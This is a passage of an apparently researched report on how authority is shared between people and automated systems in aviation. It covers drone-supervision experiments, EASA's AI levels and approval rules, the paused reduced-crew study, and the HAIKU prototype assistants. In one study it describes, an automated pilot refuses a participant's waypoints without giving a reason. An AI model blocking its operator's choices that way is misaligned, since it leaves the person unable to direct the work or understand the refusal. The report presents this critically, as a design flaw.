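Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress, but did not differ significantly from each other. The accuracy gain was about one more target per mission. Advice saved almost no work, because participants still had to look at each picture and choose a label.

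Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent to veto because people caught more of the drones' mistakes when they had to confirm each label. Under veto, they left more wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. This is consistent with complacency, and it matters because catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person there. By the paper's error counts, a person who did nothing under veto would have got about 85% of the targets right, so the people got only about one more target right per mission than if they had done nothing.

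The case for consent over advice is weaker than the paper suggests. In its discussion section, the paper says people corrected labels and chose routes best under consent. But its results show that people left more wrong labels uncorrected as the drones' autonomy increased, so they corrected labels better under advice than under consent. Nobody chose a wrong route under advice, although a difference of one person means very little.

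The study also found no significant difference in how much people trusted the drones under the four arrangements. However, the researchers had excluded six people with unusually high or low scores for trust and distrust, which could have affected this result. More than half of the participants had never used a drone, and the five-minute mission left little time for complacency to develop. Over a long shift, people might start confirming labels without looking at the pictures, which would make consent work much like veto.

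### A mission operator without a pilot

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied who should have the final say when the person aboard is a mission specialist who can't fly. In their paper *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, 27 participants played an intelligence analyst on a simulated aircraft off San Diego, flown by an automated pilot. Each participant had to work with the automated pilot to identify ships and stay out of range of the enemy ships' weapons. Participants worked with four versions of the automated pilot at two levels of task load (10 or 20 ships to classify).

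| Version | Who had authority over the route | Who kept the aircraft out of weapons range | Participants' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | The person | The person | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Shared: the automated pilot could refuse a waypoint without giving a reason | The person | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | The person | Both, with the automated pilot steering clear if the person did nothing | Clear favorite |
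| Search optimization | The person, who could ask for suggestions and accept or reject them | The person | Neutral |

Participants liked the collision-avoidance version because they kept authority over the route and could plan further ahead while the automated pilot watched for danger. They disliked the collaborative version mainly because it did not explain its decisions. A human pilot who turns down a passenger's request can say there is a thunderstorm ahead. If the automated pilot turns down a waypoint without giving a reason, the analyst can't tell whether to choose another, wait or give up.

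Agbeyibor's *Human AI Collaboration* reports preliminary results in which participants understood the situation best with search optimization, where they had to judge the automated pilot's suggestions, even though they preferred a different version. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people lose awareness when a computer makes the choice for them. A designer who relied on preferences alone might therefore pick a more comfortable system that leaves the operator less informed.

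High workload was associated with poorer mission results, but trust ratings had no significant relationship with those results. Participants with experience of AI tended to be very skeptical of the automated pilot, while those without it tended to expect too much of the automation. The preference and awareness results come from one person with one aircraft, so they don't show how preference or awareness would change with several aircraft. Judging suggestions was meant to focus attention, but doing so for five drones could take up all of that attention.

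In a related Georgia Tech study, nine emergency medical technicians and a doctor, none with piloting experience, flew simulated medical evacuations on an autonomous aircraft. They completed the missions but made more errors as the scenarios grew more complex. They asked to talk to the automated pilot instead of using a touchscreen, so that their hands would be free for the patient. Tablets pose a similar problem for single-seat fighter pilots, who also need their hands for other tasks.

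### Broad orders and micromanagement

Broad orders let one person direct more drones. In the earlier example, an operator spent 90 seconds on each drone every six minutes and could manage five. If an order such as "search this valley" took 20 seconds to give and kept a drone busy for 15 minutes, the same formula would allow 46. Nobody could keep track of 46 drones, so the limit would be how well the operator understood what the drones were doing, rather than the time needed to give orders.

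The Army and DARPA ran virtual wargames in which soldiers commanded a future company of 200 to 300 people, reinforced by large numbers of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports that the soldiers tried to micromanage the machines, which slowed their reactions and restricted their tactics. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the delays caused the soldiers to lose to companies with less human involvement.

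This is good evidence that interference has a downside, but weaker evidence that it is a mistake, because the benefit of interfering depends on how often the robots would otherwise go wrong. In a simulation, the programmers decide how competent the robots are. If they make the robots reliable, a soldier who checks every move can only lose time. One participant in the panel that discussed the wargames said "AI is hard… and robots are dumb", which is a fair reason for soldiers to keep checking real robots.

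Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, said that its pilots also "wanted to control every minute thing that the CCA was doing" at first. As they grew more comfortable, he said, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that" (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). Cantwell adds that much of this confidence came from repeated practice in virtual environments, and that seeing less data reduced the mental burden on pilots.

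The pilots' early micromanagement may have been useful, because they could learn what the drones did well by watching them closely. Their later confidence may be justified or complacent. The Air Force could find out by inserting drone errors into the simulator and comparing how many the pilots caught before and after they stopped asking for the extra data.

Even experienced pilots will sometimes need to direct a drone closely. They may know something it cannot detect, such as a change in the rules for using weapons. The software may be new, or the next action may be irreversible. Rebensky's team suggests that consent might suit reconnaissance while advice might suit missile strikes, where the extra work of choosing would be worthwhile. They also suggest switching between the two as workload changes. But a pilot in a fight would be busiest just when the drones had weapons to fire, so switching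 by workload would tend to select consent for the same strikes where the team suggests advice.

Close control of one drone also takes attention away from the others. If a pilot directing five drones spends three minutes guiding one through an attack, the other four are left alone for that time. Before starting, the pilot needs to know that each of them can stay safe that long, and what each will do if it can't.

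## Europe's proposals for AI teammates and smaller airline crews

Aircraft manufacturers want one airline pilot to fly alone for part of a long flight while the other sleeps, with better automation making up for the absent pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of that plan and is separately writing rules for AI in aviation. The two subjects overlap because EASA's example of AI that collaborates with a person is a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

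### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, classifies systems that use machine learning by how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyzes information | Full | Spotting other aircraft |
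| 1B: assistance | Supports a decision that the person makes | Full | Suggesting where to divert |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions itself under the person's supervision | Partial | A virtual copilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, but the person can override it when alerted | Limited | Flying several drones that one person oversees |
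| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Fully autonomous flight |

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that analyzes information without interacting directly with a user.

In cooperation, the system helps a person reach the person's own goal, and the designer fixes in advance who does what. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go, so they have to communicate. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Only one of them handles each task at a time, but lowering the nose also raises the speed, so each still needs information about what the other is about to do. In coactive design, the designer would list those needs.

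A system's EASA level depends on its most advanced capability and helps determine how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce. The system keeps that level for the whole flight, even while the pilot is flying by hand, so the level doesn't describe who is in control at a given moment.

William Kaliardos of the FAA objected to using levels this way, because a single number doesn't show what the person and the machine do. EASA partly meets the objection by also requiring a task-by-task description of who does what, including when the AI isn't performing as expected. Some of its other requirements are vague, such as the one for designers to support "shared situation awareness", which is hard to test. Others are easier to test, such as warning the user of unsafe operating conditions and recording enough data to show when communication with the user broke down.

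At Levels 2A and 2B, the person must be able to oversee the system fully and override it at any time. EASA considers existing cockpit rules sufficient for explanation at Level 1A. From Level 1B upward, the pilot needs enough explanation to judge whether a suggestion or action is appropriate, and at Level 2B, enough to negotiate with the system.

The timing of an AI system's messages to the crew matters as much as their content. If the system can lower the landing gear, for example, it should tell the crew first, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA accepts that, in an emergency, an explanation may not be useful until afterward. That is realistic, but it means pilots must rely on what they learned about the system in training when a wrong decision could do the most harm.

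### Approving software that learns from data

Engineers can't trace a machine-learning model's behavior to written requirements, so EASA proposes "learning assurance". The developer would have to show that the data represent the conditions the system will meet, that the model works on data it has not seen, and that it copes with all foreseeable conditions. The 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

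EASA also limits where manufacturers may use machine learning at first. It will not accept models trained on labeled examples in components that require Level A or B, the two most demanding assurance levels. It will accept models trained on unlabeled data only in Level D components, for functions whose failure would have minor effects. Sikorsky designed MATRIX to Level A, so a version that relied on machine learning for the same functions would not qualify.

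The limits depend on engineers correctly judging how serious a failure would be. Airbus, for example, rated a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major," which normally leads to Level C, where EASA would allow some machine learning. If engineers overestimate how well the crew can handle a failure, they may use a model where its failure would be more dangerous than they realize.

EASA had not turned any of this into final rules by late 2026. It published its first formal proposal, which covers Levels 1 and 2, on November 10, 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA does not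 mention a second proposal in its September summary of recent work.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft update of its guidance and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a particular case.

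### One pilot awake during the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any other airplane with more than nine passenger seats. Airlines add pilots on long flights so crew members can take turns resting. Under the manufacturers' plan, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other slept for two to two and a half hours. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Flying the whole trip with one pilot is a separate, more ambitious idea.

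Airlines would save money by needing fewer pilots on long flights. The manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training could keep the flight as safe as it is with two. The new systems would include a monitor to detect an incapacitated pilot, and the pilot could also get help from the ground.

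Existing practice gives the proposals some support. European guidance already lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. If something goes wrong during that rest, the pilot who is awake faces many of the same problems as a pilot flying alone under the proposals. But the proposed rest is about three times as long, and it would be a planned part of the flight.

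EASA commissioned the Dutch aerospace center NLR and its German counterpart, DLR, to find out whether the plan could be as safe as normal two-pilot flying. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. The researchers then examined how possible events, from a radio call to a fire, would differ with one pilot resting.

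#### If the pilot on duty falls ill or asleep

Two pilots watch each other for signs of illness. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment on subtle incapacitation in which noticing the problem took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. A pilot flying alone would need an equally good substitute for this monitoring.

One suggestion is for a flight attendant to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, an average of seven and a half minutes would pass before anyone noticed. A flight attendant might also miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Cameras that track the pilot's eyelids could detect drowsiness sooner, but the researchers doubt that they work reliably in all lighting or with sunglasses. The researchers found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation.

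Falling asleep may be the most common danger. In the survey, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other type of incapacitation or impairment. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The pilots on duty also reported being bored throughout. A drowsiness alarm is therefore more promising than an alarm for sudden collapse, which is so rare that most alarms would be false.

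#### Waking the other pilot

Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes, so Rutten and colleagues recommend that pilots not fly or help make decisions immediately after waking. Most pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow a fixed waiting period, especially if the captain was the one waking up. But pilots are poor judges of their own grogginess, so it isn't safe to let them decide when they are ready.

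The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. This gives the plan only limited support because few crews took part and the resting pilot had already been awake and in the cockpit for a short time, less than three minutes, when the fire began. The experiment therefore did not test a fire that wakes the pilot. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after the rest ended early.

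After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, realize what was happening and put on a mask within that time. An automatic descent would help both pilots, but one of them would still have to be conscious when it ended, unless the aircraft also had an automatic emergency landing system.

A handover in an emergency adds work for the pilot on duty, who has to brief a groggy colleague while dealing with the problem. Rutten and colleagues recommend that the pilot take urgent actions first and give the briefing later. In the meantime, the waking pilot could read a summary of how the aircraft's condition had changed. Such a summary could have helped the captain of Flight 447 when he returned to the cockpit.

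#### Nobody to catch a mistake

A second pilot also catches errors. In the A350 experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Pilots who ended the rest early, when they expected the medical problem to get worse, had a lower workload than those who waited.

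A complex system failure could also overload a lone pilot, though crews varied widely. The participants considered a working autopilot essential for one person to complete all the recovery actions. This is a serious weakness in the plan because some failures disconnect the autopilot, as happened on Flight 447.

A second pilot gives the crew another chance to catch an error, but that doesn't always work. Flight 447 is an imperfect argument for two pilots because the second copilot noticed the climb and the aircraft still stalled.

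### Why EASA paused the plan

The researchers concluded that safety equal to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated", according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new monitoring and briefing systems, so they could not judge how well those would work. They did not show that the plan was unsafe. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) notes that the researchers used current cockpit design as their reference.

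EASA accepted the conclusion and said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider only after manufacturers have developed and rigorously tested "smart cockpit" systems, which would manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup. In January 2025, before the study ended, EASA had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

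Pilots' unions want two qualified pilots in the cockpit and see the plan as a way to cut costs. A pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* says safety "cannot be compromised for commercial convenience" but adds that the study is not a final verdict. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that the pause followed strong union opposition and that Airbus is expected to continue its research.

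The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and the manufacturers in selling aircraft, but the unions' main safety objections match the study's findings. The manufacturers can fairly reply that a test of today's cockpits does not show what a better one could do. To support that argument, they would have to let independent researchers test the new systems, preferably in emergencies that start while a pilot is asleep.

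### Three prototype assistants

Some of the technology a smart cockpit would need already exists as prototypes. Kirwan, of the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, describes three from the European research project HAIKU in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025).

**FOCUS** helps a single pilot recover from startle. It detects startle from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, then checks whether the pilot is looking where the emergency procedure requires. If not, it highlights the right instrument. The pilot stays in charge and can cancel the help. Kirwan reports that in two simulations of a lightning strike, FOCUS helped startled airline pilots quickly regain awareness and control.

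FOCUS has to identify the emergency, so false sensor readings could lead it to highlight the wrong display. Pilots may also worry that recordings of their heart rate could affect whether they are judged medically fit to fly.

**COMBI** helps a two-pilot crew divert when their destination and backup airport both become unavailable. It weighs factors such as fuel, runway and passengers' onward travel. It suggests up to three airports in less than a minute, while crews take 12 to 15 minutes on their own. The crew can question the suggestions before choosing one.

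A tool like COMBI might have caught the lone pilot's wrong diversion in the A350 experiment. But to work as a cross-check, it should probably let the pilot choose first and then compare its answer with the pilot's, which would reduce the risk of automation bias.

**ISA** helps control towers at single-runway airports by suggesting the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and updating it when something changes. If the controller does nothing for a short time, ISA puts the new order into effect. Kirwan classes it as Level 2A, which leaves the controller with full authority, but a controller who is busy elsewhere may not have approved the change.

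Kirwan's main contribution is a list of 165 requirements for designing such systems, in eight areas that range from human-centered design to whether the organization is ready to use them. Applying the list to the three prototypes suggested that it suits designs at different stages and that design teams find it acceptable. This doesn't establish that a system meeting all 165 requirements is safer. That would require comparing versions designed with and without the list.

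*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where researchers from NLR and DLR asked 20 people developing assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports what they were struggling with. The participants wondered how to get users to trust a system and how to make the interaction smooth. They also asked whether teaming was needed at all, or whether AI would work better as just a tool. The researchers concluded that current automation is not advanced enough for effective teaming.

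The workshop is weak evidence because it lasted only 25 minutes, offered a badge to the group that listed the most challenges, and included no testing by pilots. Still, it is notable that people building digital assistants were unsure whether to build a teammate.

### Responsible for a machine that acts too fast to check

At EASA's Level 2, a collaborating system takes over part of the authority, but the person remains accountable throughout. Amy Pritchett's research group studied this same mismatch between a machine's authority and a pilot's responsibility for the flight.

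That is reasonable only if the pilot can check the system in time. The pilot has to notice what it has done, work out whether it is right, and correct it if it is wrong. If these steps take 5, 20 and 5 seconds, the pilot can catch a bad choice of airport, which may take many minutes to cause harm. But the pilot would press an override button too late to correct a wrong control movement that becomes dangerous in ten seconds.

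A designer can sometimes give the pilot time to check an action by having the machine announce it and wait, as EASA suggests for the landing gear. When waiting would be dangerous, the manufacturer has to show beforehand that the system will act correctly, because nobody will be able to check it in flight. Airliners already work this way, since no pilot checks each movement that a fly-by-wire computer orders. But many functions that are too fast to check are also critical enough to need the two highest assurance levels. EASA does not yet accept machine learning at those levels, so for now the technology fits best in functions where a pilot has time to disagree with it.

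Courts don't always leave legal responsibility with the pilot either, as the 2026 ruling against Airbus and Air France over Flight 447 shows.

A virtual copilot for a lone pilot would be harder to classify. While the pilot is well, it could be a Level 2 system. If the pilot passes out and it takes over, nobody is overseeing it, and the version of EASA's levels that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues reproduce puts actions taken after "the loss of human oversight" at Level 3B. Because a system is classified by its most advanced capability, the virtual copilot would probably count as Level 3 for the whole flight. A manufacturer could avoid this by leaving the takeover to conventional software, which the levels don't cover.

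EASA said in 2024 that Level 3 would require it to reconsider who is accountable. In September 2026, its list of questions for regulators to ask still included who remains responsible under advanced automation.

Some future jobs will have little in common with a pilot's. In EASA's example of Level 3A, one person oversees a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert signals a fault. That person depends on the alert, so blaming them for missing a fault makes little sense if the drone didn't raise one.

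Being aboard may not help much either, as in Neogi and colleagues' case of the eight-rotor electric aircraft whose innermost control system fails. A person aboard could still choose the destination or reject a landing pad with people on it, and could fairly be held responsible for those choices. The companies that design and maintain the aircraft would have to be responsible for keeping it steady.
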